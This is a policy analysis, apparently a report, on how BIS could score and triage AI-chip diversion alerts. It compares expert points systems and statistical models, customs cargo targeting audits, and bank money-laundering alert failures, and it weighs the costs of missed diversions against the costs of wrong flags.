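**Expert points.** Investigators estimate the ratios and turn them into points, with one point for each doubling of the odds. A ratio of 4 is worth 2 points, and a ratio of 6 is worth about 3. Case A starts at −7 because odds of 1:99 are close to seven halvings below even. It gets 3 points for location, 2 for the shipment, and 2 for the buyer and reseller together. The total is 0, or even odds, which is close to the exact 49%. Rounding can cause larger errors. If the buyer and reseller got 2 points each, the total would be 2, or 80%, while exact multiplication gives 69%.

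A points-based score needs no past cases and is easy to explain to a court or a buyer. But such scores are common in medicine, and *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that expert-written ones can be too cautious, slow to change and weak in new populations. Slowness may be a bigger problem for chip tracking, because smuggling routes change faster than most diseases do.

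**Rule lists.** A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides its rank. For example, a quick reply from a banned country might go to the top, followed by an unexplained silence at a new buyer. Analysts can check the list easily, but all cases under one rule are tied, and several weak signs cannot combine to raise a case's rank. Case A might match no rule, since none of its four signs is strong alone. Smugglers could also learn the list and avoid its triggers, a danger that Freitas and colleagues see in any ranking system.

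**Logistic regression** is a standard statistical method that learns the weights for all the signs at once, which lets it correct for much of the overlap between them. It works like a points system whose points are learned from data and add up on a log-odds scale. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated regressions with ten predictors to find how much data they need to produce stable probabilities. When the predictors were normally distributed and 5% of the records were positive, a regression needed between 1,095 and 3,124 records, or about 55 to 156 positives.

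The strongest predictors needed the fewest records, but the standard planning formula recommended too few for them, 652 where the simulation required 1,095. With strong predictors, the fitted model can predict probabilities that are far too extreme, especially if a sign appears in every diversion and in no innocent alert, as could easily happen with chips. These simulations were a best case, because the predictors were independent and the model had the right form.

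There are not yet enough confirmed cases to fit a regression on them alone. Public sources describe only a little over ten smuggling schemes, and 512 chips from one scheme are not independent examples. If 1% of cases are diversions, BIS would have to review about 5,500 randomly chosen cases to find 55.

**More flexible models.** Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, and neural networks learn layers of weights. All of them can find complicated patterns, such as a forwarder that is suspicious only on one route, but they need more data. In simulations based on medical records, *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) found that logistic regression ranked patients stably with about 20 to 50 positive cases per variable, while random forests and neural networks were still unstable with more than 200.

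*Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, a recent surgical study, shows the same problem with 55 cases of poor wound healing, a scale closer to chip smuggling. On the training data, boosted trees scored 0.925 and logistic regression 0.864, where the score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with poor healing above a random patient without it. Logistic regression was more stable on patients the models had not seen.

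Simple models may not lose much accuracy. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, fitted a regression to US court records, scaled its weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers. This produced a checklist with two items, the defendant's age and number of missed court dates. A 23-year-old with one missed date got 12 points, 6 for age and 6 for the missed date. The checklist predicted missed court dates about as well as a random forest with 64 features, and simple rules often did comparably well on 22 other datasets. But the study drew on 165,000 cases, so it supports using a short checklist for chips without showing what the weights should be.

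Microsoft's ranking, described by Freitas and colleagues, avoids the need for confirmed cases in another way, by giving more weight to signals that are rare across all incidents. The score is a sum, so the software shows the analyst exactly which terms contributed most to an incident's rank. Experts who reviewed the top ten incidents at 1,000 organizations approved 92.8% of the choices. A rare signal isn't necessarily a sign of an attack, though, so security researchers adjust the weights by hand, mostly downward. With chips, the first buyer from a small country would look unusual even if it was honest. The score measures urgency, not probability, so an analyst can't multiply it by the number of chips to get an expected loss.

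A points system based on experts' estimates of likelihood ratios is the best place for BIS to start. It works without past cases, gives probabilities that analysts can correct, and lets them see the reasons for each score. As reviews accumulate, BIS could replace the experts' estimates with measured ratios, and it could try regression once it has enough separate diversions. Both steps would require BIS to record every sign in every case it reviews, including innocent cases that never reach a court.

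## What does customs cargo targeting show about ranking by risk?

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has scored incoming cargo since 1999. Its Automated Targeting System adds up points from weighted rules, much like the expert points suggested for case A, and officers use the total to help decide which shipments to examine. The system is the closest large precedent for ranking chip alerts, and government auditors have documented many of its problems.

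### From advance data to an open container

A sea carrier must send CBP its cargo manifest 24 hours before loading US-bound containers at a foreign port. By the same deadline, the importer must generally supply ten more pieces of information, such as the country of origin. The carrier also sends a plan showing where each container sits on the ship and messages recording the containers' movements. The system merges all this into one record per shipment.

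CBP then applies the rules to that record. *Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, divides them into two kinds. Strategic rules pick out general patterns, and CBP tests them repeatedly before using them. Tactical rules pick out specific entries that intelligence has linked to a threat, so CBP can usually update them in time to act on a tip. Some rules check the companies in the record against known terrorists and past offenders, and others look for gaps, such as a missing address.

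Each rule that finds something adds its weight to the score, and the total determines whether the shipment is rated low, medium or high risk. Invalid information makes a high rating more likely, while belonging to CBP's trusted-trader program makes a low one more likely. The rules draw on officers' experience, trends, past cases and raw intelligence, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). The system records which rules produced each result, so an analyst can check why a shipment scored high. CBP scores cargo and vehicles this way, but it compares travelers with watch lists and suspicious patterns instead.

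Exports also get risk scores, based on the filings that exporters submit. Shipments of AI servers from the United States therefore already go through a risk-scoring system, although DHS's examples of its uses are finding sanctions violations, smuggled currency and drugs, not diverted chips.

After scoring, analysts at US ports must review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment bound for their area. Analysts at the National Targeting Center in Sterling, Virginia, work at the national level and can use classified databases. An analyst might search for an address online, look up a company's officers and assets, or check visa records, and may find that a medium score came from a clerical error.

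Analysts at all six units GAO visited treated the score as a starting point. They can choose a low-risk shipment for examination, but they must hold a high-risk one unless their research resolves the concern. In some places, the system automatically holds any shipment that scores above a set threshold.

CBP tries to examine the riskiest containers before they sail. In September 2024, 61 foreign ports were taking part in its program to do this, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). CBP staff ask local officers to scan a container with radiation detectors or imaging equipment, and to open it if the scan suggests a weapon or contraband. If the local government refuses, CBP can order the carrier not to load the container, or can flag it for examination in the United States.

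### What the audits found

In fiscal year 2011, CBP scanned 4.13% of the containers that arrived by sea, or about 550,000 out of 13.4 million. GAO reported that over roughly the following year, among shipments in which officers found a potential threat, the scoring system had rated only 6.3% as high risk and the rest as medium or low. Among examined shipments without a threat, it had rated 3.6% as high risk.

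The high-risk label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 6.3 / 3.6, or 1.75. If a chip alert had a 1% prior probability of diversion, a sign with the same ratio would raise it to only 1.7%.

The score may have performed better than CBP's assessment suggested, which came 18 months after it introduced the rules. CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so it counted shipments that resembled its idea of one, and nobody could check whether that idea was accurate. Analysts also chose some of the lower-rated shipments because something looked wrong, so the examined group probably contained more low-scoring threats than a random sample would. But a score that isn't clearly much better than chance is a poor basis for holding anyone's cargo, and CBP didn't know how well its score worked.

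GAO mainly criticized the way CBP had chosen those rules. CBP had drawn up five versions and worked out how many shipments each would rate as high risk, which determines how many examinations the ports must do. It had no documents showing that the version it picked would catch more threats than the old one. The choice is understandable because workload is much easier to forecast than accuracy, but a lighter workload doesn't mean that a version is better at catching threats.

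CBP changed its procedures in May 2015. Managers must now compare any proposed version of the rules with the existing one, and GAO notes that they must also review the rules after two consecutive quarters below the performance target. CBP has had years to revise the rules covered by the audit, so the audit's figures are best treated as historical. Since then, CBP has deployed 59 AI systems, according to The Loadstar, some of which score cargo.

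Newer audits focus more on how CBP runs and evaluates its screening than on the formula. CBP's scanning program aims to inspect all "designated high-risk" containers and commercial vehicles, but CBP has not clearly defined that goal, according to a 2026 GAO statement about a September 2025 audit. Without a clear definition, nobody can tell whether CBP has met it. DHS's inspector general found that 166 of the 361 scanning systems installed since 2019 had been out of service at some point, in some cases for as long as 344 days, according to Latin Times. The same office's audit of international mail screening found that CBP had not evaluated whether the screening was effective, HSToday reports.

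### Air cargo and unresolved referrals

AI servers usually travel by air, so CBP's system for air cargo is a closer comparison than its system for ships. Before loading a US-bound plane, carriers send CBP six pieces of data: the air waybill number, the shipper, the recipient, a description of the goods, the number of packages and the weight. The system applies its rules to this data, and analysts can ask the carrier for more information or an extra security check.

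GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) estimated that the system selected less than 0.5% of shipments for manual review, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. CBP temporarily held 0.0001%, or one in a million. CBP explained that most air shipments come from known, high-volume shippers.

The weak point was follow-up on the shipments that CBP flagged as high risk. Carriers must resolve CBP's referrals before the cargo flies, but the DHS inspector general found that carriers had not fully resolved 138 of 309 randomly sampled referrals (45%) from fiscal years 2017 and 2018 (DHS OIG, 2020). The inspector general blamed inadequate policies and procedures at CBP and the Transportation Security Administration. A November 2025 rule introduced an enhanced version of the program, but CBP has extended the phased enforcement period to May 2027.

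The same thing could easily happen with chips. Under the division of labor suggested earlier, chip designers and data centers would do much of the work of clearing alerts. If BIS asked an operator for photographs of a rack and nobody checked whether they had arrived, a good ranking would achieve little. BIS would need to track each request until it was answered, and it could review a sample of closed cases to check the quality of the answers.

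### Models that learn from past inspections

Many customs services care most about revenue. The most common fraud is undervaluation, in which an importer declares goods at less than their real price to pay less duty. Inspectors can confirm a tax shortfall far more easily than a terrorist plot, so researchers have plenty of confirmed cases to train models on.

Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) built one of these models, *DATE*, and discussed its deployment with Nigeria's customs service. *DATE* first builds decision trees, which sort declarations by their features. A neural network then learns which branches of the trees matter most for a particular importer and type of goods. The model predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would raise.

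*DATE* tests its ranking on customs records in which 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent. Of the top-ranked 1%, 92.7% were fraudulent, and that 1% accounted for 49.3% of the revenue that inspectors could have recovered. In a batch of 100,000 declarations, 1,000 inspections would therefore find 927 of the 2,240 frauds, or about 41%. Random inspection catches fraud roughly in proportion to the share inspected (*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, 2021), so 1,000 random inspections would find about 22.

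*DATE* therefore did about 41 times better than chance, while CBP's high-risk label did less than twice as well as chance. Part of the difference is that *DATE* had an easier problem, since CBP was looking for something it had never seen. Undervaluation is common, the same importers can do it repeatedly, and inspectors learn each time whether the goods were undervalued.

Chip diversion falls somewhere between the two. Investigators have confirmed some diversions, but only a few, and a smuggler can change companies between deals, as English allegedly did in the Georgia case. It would be rash to expect a chip score to come close to *DATE*'s results. The ratio of 1.75 is a warning of how badly a sensible-looking set of rules can do.

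*DATE* also had the unusual advantage of being tested on data from a place where officers had inspected nearly every declaration. Without such data, researchers cannot measure how much fraud a ranking misses, because they do not know the outcomes for the declarations it would have skipped. *GraphFC* notes that inspection rates above 90% are rare, and its model is designed for customs services that know the outcomes for only a small share of their records. The model connects declarations in a graph, so that the result of one inspection can inform predictions about related shipments that nobody has inspected.

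BIS would also have a few confirmed diversions and many unexamined cases. Linking chip cases by seller or address, with the caution already described for resellers, would help it learn more from each confirmed diversion.

### Keeping some inspections for exploration

Updating a ranking with results from only its highest-scoring cases can cause it to keep missing diversion elsewhere. Suppose the first version of a chip score rates Malaysian cases as riskier than Turkish ones, and BIS reviews only the highest scores. BIS will confirm diversions in Malaysia and none in Turkey, because it hasn't looked there. If analysts then update the weights from those results, the next version will score Malaysian cases even higher, and the data won't reveal the mistake.

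In fraud research, exploitation means reviewing the most suspicious cases, while exploration means reviewing the cases most useful for training the model, even if they are less likely to be fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) treats the two as competing objectives because exploratory reviews use up some of investigators' limited time.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2022) simulated a customs service in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, using several years of records from three African countries. The simulated service repeatedly chose declarations to inspect, learned the results and updated its model. Inspecting only the most suspicious declarations raised more revenue at first. Inspecting a mixture of suspicious declarations and ones the model was uncertain about eventually did better, because trade patterns changed and the model had learned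 about the new ones from the uncertain declarations.

Checking the cases the model cannot classify helps it tell suspicious cases from innocent ones, but won't reveal schemes it confidently rates as harmless. For example, a long-established cloud company that has begun selling off servers could be missed this way, but a random sample can include it.

CBP does have random checks. At all six units GAO visited, officials said their ports examined some containers regardless of risk, for example every seventh container coming off a ship. A smuggler might be able to predict and avoid a fixed interval like that. A separate CBP program picks shipments at random to measure how many comply with trade and security laws.

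For example, an office that could review 100 chip cases a month might take 80 from the top of the ranking, 10 uncertain cases, and 10 at random from everything else. The random cases would usually turn out to be cut cables and delayed deliveries. Investigators would probably resent them, and a manager with a backlog would want to drop them first, so a written rule would need to require them. The number of random checks needed for a fair test is a separate statistical question.

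### What would work for chips

BIS could copy the timing of CBP's data collection. CBP asks for shipment records while it can still refuse to let a container sail, which gives carriers a strong reason to supply them. BIS has the same leverage while it considers a license application, so it could ask then for the data center's address, evidence of its power supply, the names of every intermediary, and a commitment to report serial numbers on delivery. Asking after an alert would be much less effective because the buyer would already have the chips.

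The two kinds of rules would also suit chip-tracking alerts. A tactical rule could have moved any case involving "SANDKYAN", the fake brand in Operation Gatekeeper, to the top of the list the day investigators learned the name. The ratio for a general sign, such as a newly formed buyer, affects thousands of cases, so it should change only after a test against past reviews. BIS should compare the diversions that the old and new versions catch and the reviews they require, a comparison CBP failed to make in 2011.

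Other parts of the customs model depend on advantages that BIS doesn't have. CBP can usually open the container, while a chip alert often concerns a building abroad. CBP relies on foreign officers to check containers overseas, but if they refuse, it can keep the container off the ship because the cargo is bound for the United States. By the time a chip alert appears, the goods have already left. BIS can threaten to deny the buyer's next license, but that won't deter a shell company that never planned to apply for one.

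CBP also gets a clearer answer from an examination than BIS does from an inspection, because the contents of the box either match the papers or don't. An inspection of dummy servers like those in the New York case could be recorded as innocent, and a score trained on that result would treat the warning signs around the buyer as harmless. BIS should therefore record how thorough each inspection was.

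Customs targeting also operates at a much larger scale than chip tracking. GAO's *U.S. Ports of Entry* (2026) reports that more than 88,000 truck, rail and sea containers entered the United States each day in fiscal year 2024. CBP made 57,360 trade seizures in fiscal year 2025, up from 48,444 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. Even a small share of those seizures would give a model far more confirmed cases than the ten or so known chip-smuggling schemes.

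Prevention can make the shortage of confirmed cases worse. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* points out that when suspected fraud is blocked automatically, nobody finds out what the customer would have done. Similarly, if BIS refused a license to every buyer with a high score, it would never learn which of them would have diverted the chips. That loss of information would often be acceptable for a large order, but BIS should not count the refusals as confirmed diversions when it updates its weights.

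Port officers must decide about a container within days, while ships keep arriving, so they cannot wait to compare it with next week's cargo. Most silent chips, by contrast, could wait a few days, so BIS could rank a week's cases together and start with the worst. BIS should not hold a fast reply from a server in Hong Kong for the weekly ranking, because the smuggler may soon unplug the machine.

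## What do banks' money-laundering alerts show about triage?

US law requires banks to watch for and report suspected money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. Large banks rely on automatic alerts to detect it, and few of these alerts lead to a police inquiry. Regulators have fined several banks for handling alerts badly, and the settlements describe how these systems work in more detail than a company would normally publish.

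### From a rule to a police inquiry

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024, describes how a large bank screens payments for money laundering. Software checks payments against a set of rules. A typical rule flags a personal account that receives several transfers adding up to $10,000 within five business days. A match produces an alert, and an analyst either closes it or passes it on for investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of detecting it. Police and other agencies can search these reports and may ask the bank for more records.

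The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by a trade group of large banks, gives figures for most of these steps.

| Step | 19 US banks in 2017 | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | – |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | Over 640,000 | About 4% |
| Reports that drew a follow-up inquiry | About 25,600, if the median held for all 19 banks | 4% (median) |

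On these figures, about one alert in 625 led to a police inquiry, so the alerts' precision is 4% if a report counts as a success and 0.16% if only an inquiry does. BIS would also have to define success before it could measure the precision of its own alerts. Counting only confirmed diversions would give a much lower figure than counting every case that still looked suspicious after review.

The banks had also labeled about 2.36 million customers as high risk. A median of roughly 6% of them were reported, and 0.3% were the subject of a follow-up inquiry. The work took more than 14,000 people and about $2.4 billion, though the money also paid for other duties, such as reporting large cash transactions.

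### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank decided how many alerts it wanted and set its software to produce that number, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that generated the most. An employee noted that the number of alerts the bank reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels." In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

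With a fixed threshold, twice as much suspicious activity produces roughly twice as many alerts. With a cap on the number of alerts, that number stays the same and the cutoff rises, so the bank misses more suspicious activity.

From 2007, the bank's staff sampled activity from just below the cutoff and had investigators review it to see what the bank was missing. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had resulted in a report. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. Around 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

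A separate rule suppressed new alerts on any account for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious its new activity looked. In a limited review of three monitoring rules, the bank found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A similar rule for chips would be dangerous, because if BIS closed a case because a cut cable explained the alert and then ignored the site for 90 days, the operator could move the chips in that time.

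When U.S. Bank went back over parts of the period, it generated more than 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on over $700 million of suspicious activity. Its parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

An export agency with a fixed number of reviewers also has a cap on how many alerts it can review, even if the cap is unwritten. This is hard to avoid, but the agency can count the cases it leaves unopened and regularly review a sample of them. U.S. Bank's compliance chief removed the caps from a presentation to the chief executive, who could have hired more investigators but did not learn of the problem from it.

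### TD Bank's missing rules

TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice. Its monitoring rules excluded all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks and several other types of payment. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, which agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

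FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that TD's managers repeatedly turned down new rules because they would produce alerts. TD admits only the facts in its plea, so the order's other claims are FinCEN's findings. When staff reviewed the rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives," so staff could take countries off the list but not add any. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to apply some of its terrorist-financing rules to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, because they would have produced too many alerts.

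The rules that did cover Zelle were meant for large wire transfers. One rule required $10,000 of transfers within five business days to trigger an alert, but Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. The bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

TD also adjusted its rules mainly to raise the share of alerts that became reports. Deleting rules is an easy way to raise this share, because deleted rules produce no false alerts. If BIS judged a chip score only by its precision, it could make the same mistake by dropping groups of chips that were hard to check. Along with the precision, it should publish the share of exported computing power that the checks cover.

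Bad data left another gap in the bank's monitoring. In June 2023, about 7% of its outgoing international wires carried the US country code, so the rules for risky countries did not apply to them. Location checks that start from export declarations would similarly miss chips like Hao Global's.

Clearing TD's backlog of alerts also created a backlog of account closures. In 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting. As it worked through them, it found more customers whose accounts it wanted to close, but for a time only one employee reviewed requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. Faster triage of chip alerts would likewise have little effect if agents didn't act on the resulting cases before the servers were moved.

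### Sampling on both sides of the line

Banks adjust their alert rules through a process called threshold tuning. Suppose a bank reviews every case scoring 60 or more. To test that threshold, it could mix 200 random cases scoring 60 to 65 with 200 scoring 55 to 60 and give them to investigators who don't know the scores. If 12% of the higher group and 1% of the lower group are suspicious, 60 is a useful threshold. If the figures are 12% and 10%, cases just below the threshold are almost as likely to be suspicious as those just above it, and the bank should review more of them if it can. If both figures are close to zero, it could raise the threshold and spend the time elsewhere.

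U.S. Bank's results were extreme. Half of the transactions just below its cutoff deserved a report, compared with only 4% of all alerts in the 2017 survey. The consultant's 38% came from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 27% to 50%. The consultant also counted activity that merely lacked an explanation, which is a looser standard than the one for a report. Even so, a rate of about 27% would strongly suggest that the limits were too tight.

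This kind of test shows whether to move the threshold slightly, but not how much crime the system misses. It won't find a scheme that scores 10, and it would have found nothing among TD's unmonitored checks, because they had no score. It also relies on the judgment of investigators, who may clear real crimes or flag innocent activity. For example, an inspector fooled by dummy servers could make the threshold look better than it was.

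### What happens when a model closes alerts

A bank could also train a model to rank its alerts and close the weakest without human review. A large cut in false alarms means little without the number of real cases lost. For example, a model might close 80% of the alerts analysts would have dismissed and 10% of those they would have reported. Applied to the 16 million alerts in the 2017 survey, it would remove about 12.3 million false alarms and raise the share of alerts that became reports from 4% to about 16%. It would also lose 64,000 reports, of which about 2,560 would have drawn a follow-up inquiry if the losses were random.

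That could be a good trade if the bank used the spare hours to examine new areas, such as TD's checks, but it would be a bad one if the bank just cut staff. BIS would also have to count the chips in the cases it lost, as well as the cases themselves.

A model trained on past decisions also learns what analysts chose to report rather than which customers were criminals. Someone independent should test it, and the U.S. Bank case shows how easily a company can fake such a test. The manager of the bank's monitoring software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that it made sense, assuring the colleague that he wasn't really validating anything.

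### Why firms report too much

A bank that misses a launderer risks a large fine, but usually faces little penalty for filing a useless report. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a 2018 statement to the Senate on behalf of large banks, argues that examiners grade banks on policies and countable results, such as the number of alerts and reports, without considering whether they helped the police. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* similarly objects that reports are judged mainly on how clear and complete they are when filed. This leads to defensive reporting, in which banks file mostly to protect themselves. In American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering*, Camden Fine, a former head of a community bankers' association, compared the reports to "hay straws" piling up around a needle that may not be there.

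In a survey of banks, a suspicious activity report took an average of 21.41 hours to file, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Suppose an hour costs $100 and a missed report costs the bank $500,000 in expected penalties, both invented figures. Filing then costs about $2,100, so the bank should file whenever the chance that the activity is criminal exceeds about 0.4%. If filing took only 1.98 hours, that threshold would fall to about 0.04%. Making reports easier to file would therefore lead banks to file more weak ones.

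A bank first decides which activity to examine, and the cost of staff pushes it to examine less. It then decides whether to report what it examined, and fear of a fine pushes it to report more. U.S. Bank and TD could therefore report too little despite that fear. The same bank can send FinCEN many weak reports from one set of rules and miss serious crimes because it refused to add another set.

Chip makers would face the same pressures under the Chip Security Act. If they had to report only "credible information" of diversion, as in the July 2025 draft, a cautious company would probably report almost anything, while a careless one could avoid looking for evidence. Requiring companies to report every unresolved alert would stop them from deciding what is credible, but they might still choose how strict the location check is. A designer that accepted any reply reaching a server in Singapore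 within 30 milliseconds would report very little, since a chip in Shenzhen could pass. BIS should set the tolerance and the time allowed for repairs.

BIS could also tell companies which of their reports were useful. Without this feedback, a company can't learn which of its alerts were a waste of time. Congress wanted banks to get more feedback of this kind when it rewrote the money-laundering law in 2020, according to FinCEN's latest proposal, published by govinfo.

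### The case for keeping bulk reports

Police can benefit from a report without contacting the bank, so the 4% follow-up rate probably understates how useful the reports are. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, FinCEN counts 63.9 million searches of its database in a year and found that 90% of the officials it surveyed valued the data. The institute fairly objects that people will always call free information valuable, and that the survey doesn't measure what officials did with it. The search count shows that officials use the database, but not how often it helps them solve a case.

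Better evidence comes from patterns across many reports. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that it linked to about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Raising the dollar thresholds for reporting would leave fewer reports to analyze. GAO found that doubling them would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018 and cash reports by 65%, and law enforcement agencies were concerned about the loss.

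Bulk data is useful only if an investigator can find the right entry. U.S. Bank filed about 5,000 cash reports that gave the wrong beneficiary, so a search for the real company's name would have missed them. At TD, branch employees reported two people "working together" to deposit cash, but the bank's report to FinCEN didn't clearly explain the connection. Chip alerts should therefore use standard fields, including serial numbers and the reseller's registration number, instead of a written narrative.

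This suggests that BIS could store every unresolved chip alert in a searchable file and send only the highest-ranked cases to its reviewers. Weak alerts would take few resources to keep and could still be linked later, although the file would strengthen the surveillance objection.

### The reform now under way

The Treasury is trying to reduce banks' paperwork. In October 2025 regulators confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (NCUA 2025). FinCEN (2025) said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity." This saves time, but BIS should not copy the policy, because BIS needs records of innocent cases to measure its likelihood ratios.

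The larger change is a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), banks would direct more attention to riskier customers, and FinCEN generally would not penalize a bank with a properly designed program unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. When deciding on penalties, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank gave law enforcement highly useful information and whether it used effective new tools such as AI. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect everything, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

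The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, but the rules were still proposals in late October. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that the department may raise the dollar thresholds for reports and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports a dispute over whether the reform will make supervision smarter or weaker. Its emphasis on useful reports would remove much of banks' incentive to over-report. But it also includes a provision that examiners and auditors should not substitute their subjective judgment for the bank's, which risks weakening supervision. TD told a regulator that it had left domestic transfers unmonitored because it rated them as low risk, and later couldn't find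 any documents to support that. An auditor who had deferred to the bank's view of its risks might have accepted the explanation.

According to Morrison Foerster, on 14 August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their real owners to the government. The exemption is already in effect, so a front company like Hao Global would no longer have to file its owner's name with FinCEN. An analyst with an alert about its chips would have to find the owner through the company's bank or through state registers, which often don't list one.

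## How much evidence should each response require, given what is at stake?

After ranking the cases, BIS would still have to decide what to do about each one. Asking an operator for a photograph of a rack is almost no trouble, so BIS could do it on a faint suspicion, but holding up a $600 million order could badly hurt an innocent company. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, the probability of diversion above which BIS should use it. The threshold depends on how much harm the response would prevent if the suspicion is right and how much it would cause if the suspicion is wrong.

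### What a missed diversion costs

The hardware is the easiest part to price. At the illustrative $280,000 per eight-chip server, each diverted chip is worth $35,000. Rents give a higher figure. Oracle has reportedly agreed to rent Tencent 100,000 AI chips at its sites in Southeast Asia for roughly $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That is $70,000 per chip, or about $1.60 an hour, 43% below the standard H100 rate. But the rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff, so it overstates what a bare chip is worth to a smuggler's customer.

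Neither figure measures the harm to US security that the controls are meant to prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security fears that restricted companies could use the computing power to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Nobody appears to have published a dollar value for that harm, so the price of a chip has to stand in for it.

Computing power is easier to compare than harm. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. On that estimate, a smuggled chip would increase China's new supply by a percentage 21 to 49 times as large as the same chip would increase America's.

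The loss per chip also depends on what a Chinese company can buy legally. A January 2026 rule lets BIS license chips such as the H200 for China, provided shipments there stay at or below half of US volume and buyers screen out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A diverted H100 is therefore a smaller gain for a company with a license to buy H200s than it was in 2025. A diverted Blackwell chip is a larger gain, because President Trump declined to allow sales of even the version Nvidia designed for China. The license's conditions on who may use the chips also don't apply to any diverted chip.

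A missed diversion may also encourage other smugglers. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit *G* on each chip that gets through and loses *S* on each one that officers seize. Smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of seizure is below *G* / (*G* + *S*). With an invented profit of $10,000 and a loss of $30,000, that threshold is 25%. Prison sentences raise *S*, but each scheme that succeeds lowers other smugglers' estimate of the risk. This is a good reason to treat a missed diversion as a larger loss than the price of the hardware. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for chips, so how much larger is a guess.

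A single customer can account for a very large loss. Megaspeed's founder reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between her company and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). If, for example, 5% of them by value had, $600 million worth of chips would have been diverted.

### What a wrong flag costs

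No scoring system for chip alerts exists, so there are no records of the harm false alerts cause. The closest evidence comes from the November 2026 licensing rule, which created difficulties for both honest and dishonest buyers.

Inspections take staff time, but nobody appears to have published the cost of an end-use check, so the $200,000 per inspection used below is invented. The company under inspection also spends time on it. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), Commerce is putting more effort into enforcement and less into working with industry. Companies that get less guidance will probably make more innocent paperwork mistakes, which would produce more alerts.

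A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which could not establish whether the halt was temporary. At Tencent's rate, a chip earns about $38 a day, so delaying 20,000 chips would cost their owner about $770,000 in revenue a day.

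The largest documented sums at stake are in loans. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud project that Nvidia is helping to develop, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026. Its banks are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia, and efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026). Four other loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bankers in Singapore warned that loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia could slow by six to twelve months.

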